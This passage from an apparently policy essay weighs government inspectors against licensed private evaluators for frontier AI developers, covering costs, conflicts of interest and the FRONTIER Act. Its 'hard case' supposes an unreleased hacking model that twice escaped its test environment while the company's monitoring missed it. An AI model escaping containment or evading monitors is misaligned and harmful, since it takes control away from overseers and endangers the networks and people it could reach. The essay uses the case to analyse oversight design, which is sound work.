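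These figures leave out computing power, which could cost more than the staff. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of computing credit in six days at OpenAI. At the same rate, 250 working days at each of six developers would cost $100 million a year. Routine inspection should need far less than an investigation into a major incident, but even a tenth of the OpenAI rate would add $10 million a year. The law could require developers to supply the computing power, as OpenAI did for METR, but it should then also stop them from rationing it.

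Governments may find it harder to recruit staff than to fund them. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just under $200,000, well below what a good researcher can earn at a frontier developer. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Several American financial regulators have their own, higher pay scales, and Congress could create another for AI inspectors. Even so, 54 experienced people would be a noticeable share of the few hundred specialists who worked outside the developers in early 2026.

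Fees could pay for the programme, as they do for nuclear inspection. If developers split the cost of the basic version equally, each would pay $2.7 million a year.

### Licensed private evaluators

Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on private organisations licensed by the government, which it calls independent verification organisations. Developers would have to hire one only if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The organisation would assess the company continuously, including its internal use of models, and would report at least every six months to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The bill requires access to systems, records and staff on request, but not a permanent presence on site.

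Licensing outside evaluators would be the quickest way to build capacity. METR, Apollo and others already have the skills, can pay more than the civil service and can move people between projects. If one organisation did poor work, the department could revoke its licence, whereas a government can't easily replace its own inspectorate. Competing evaluators may also improve their methods faster than a single agency would.

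Each developer would choose and pay its own evaluator. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new state laws on AI evaluators, pointed out that such contracts can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would leave most rules on conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. It would also give licensed evaluators almost complete immunity from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But with immunity, the main penalty for carelessness would be the possible loss of a licence, and the department might hesitate to revoke one if there were only three evaluators.

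Two changes would remove much of this weakness. The department could assign the evaluators, and developers could pay into a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. A few officials could also work alongside each private team to repeat some of its tests, handle classified information and make sure that serious findings reached the government. With one official at each of six developers and the same 18 people at headquarters, the public part would need 27 staff and cost $8.1 million a year on the earlier assumptions, excluding the private evaluators' costs.

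The bill's future is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, wants a government agency to review the most advanced models and has said third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators. The original federal bill would override state laws on third-party evaluation, though Trahan's new version would reportedly override only weaker ones.

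### A hard case

Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer is using an unreleased model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers. The model has twice escaped its test environment, and the company's monitoring missed both escapes. The developer says everything about the model is a trade secret. An intelligence agency has heard about the model and wants to use it against foreign networks.

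If the evaluator is a public official, the trade-secret claim limits whom the official may tell, but it doesn't justify withholding evidence the official has a legal right to see. The harder problem is that the official's superiors work for the government that wants the model. They could classify the finding, accept a weak remedy or move the official to another laboratory. They might also pass details of the model to the intelligence agency, and the government would then be using safety inspections to acquire technology.

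A licensed private evaluator has no superior in government and could not be moved so easily. The developer couldn't use trade secrecy to refuse access either, since the FRONTIER Act lets developers impose only reasonable precautions. If the evaluator judged the danger imminent, the secretary of commerce would hear of it within three days. But the secretary is a member of the president's cabinet and could decide to do nothing. The bill requires the secretary to tell Congress about an emergency order, but not about a decision against one. The evaluator might also hesitate to press the matter, because the developer pays its fee and the secretary's department grants its licence.

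The bill's definitions could make inaction easier to defend. Its standard weighs a model's expected benefits against its risks, and officials might count an advantage over foreign hackers as a large benefit. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the intelligence agency took over the model and ran it lawfully, the danger from that use might not count, although the developer's own use still would.

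One useful feature of the private design is that state attorneys general who opted in would receive the evaluator's regular reports, and an official in California has no reason to want what the intelligence agency wants. A state attorney general could sue over some breaches, such as a refusal of access, but couldn't suspend the model. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap, because the judge would hear the case only if the Commerce Department brought it.

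Neither design is safe when the company and the government both want the model to keep running. Both would be safer if the law barred officials from using inspection findings for intelligence or procurement. The agency could still buy access to the model openly, under whatever safety conditions applied to other customers. The law could also require anyone who received an urgent warning and decided not to act on it to explain why in writing, perhaps within 72 hours, to a legislative committee with access to secrets. In Britain this could be the Intelligence and Security Committee.

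A bolder solution would let the evaluator go straight to a judge, who could hear the case in secret. An overcautious evaluator might then halt valuable work or reveal a model that the government had good reason to hide. But the judge could reject a weak case, and the evaluator would want to protect its reputation. For a model that had already escaped twice, the risk of an unnecessary hearing seems worth taking.

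### Leaks, misuse, delay and false assurance

A permanent government presence would create a greater security risk at the agency's headquarters, which would hold the secrets of six competitors in one place, than at the laboratories. Any inspector might leak, but filling four posts, including cover, adds only six people to a company that may employ thousands. Central government records have been stolen on a much larger scale. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken records on 21.5 million people, including the files of security clearance applicants. The agency should therefore leave detailed evidence on each developer's premises and send only short findings to headquarters. If the developer might destroy the evidence, a court could hold a sealed copy.

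A more serious objection is that the government could misuse its power to stop dangerous models, for example to punish a company the president dislikes. When the American government made Anthropic cut off its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the company complained that officials had shown almost none of their evidence, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article. Hatheway argues that a review staffed by the intelligence services would be no better than leaving decisions to company executives.

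But governments can misuse their power without inspectors, and critics of the June order would say they already have. Trahan has called federal oversight of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Her bill would require written reasons for a final order and would forbid any other federal action to suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could try to get round this by giving a different reason, such as export control, but a company would still have something to show a court.

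Delay is a concern mainly if developers must wait for approval. The newsletter amuse on X warns that if a release needed a signature from one of three qualified firms, a shortage of evaluators could in effect ban releases. Resident officials do not need to approve anything. They can follow a model through its training and raise problems early, when they are easier to fix. They would still take up engineers' time, and some companies would hold back a release to avoid an argument. Limiting how long a halt can last without review would reduce delays.

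The hardest objection to answer may be that the public would assume a laboratory with government inspectors is safe. A developer may encourage this belief in its advertising or in court. Yet inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant while acid ate through the reactor lid. American rules already forbid medical device makers to suggest that registering with the Food and Drug Administration means official approval. An AI law could similarly forbid developers to suggest that hosting inspectors means official approval. Each public report should also list the systems inspectors did not examine, so that readers do not mistake an untested safeguard for a sound one.
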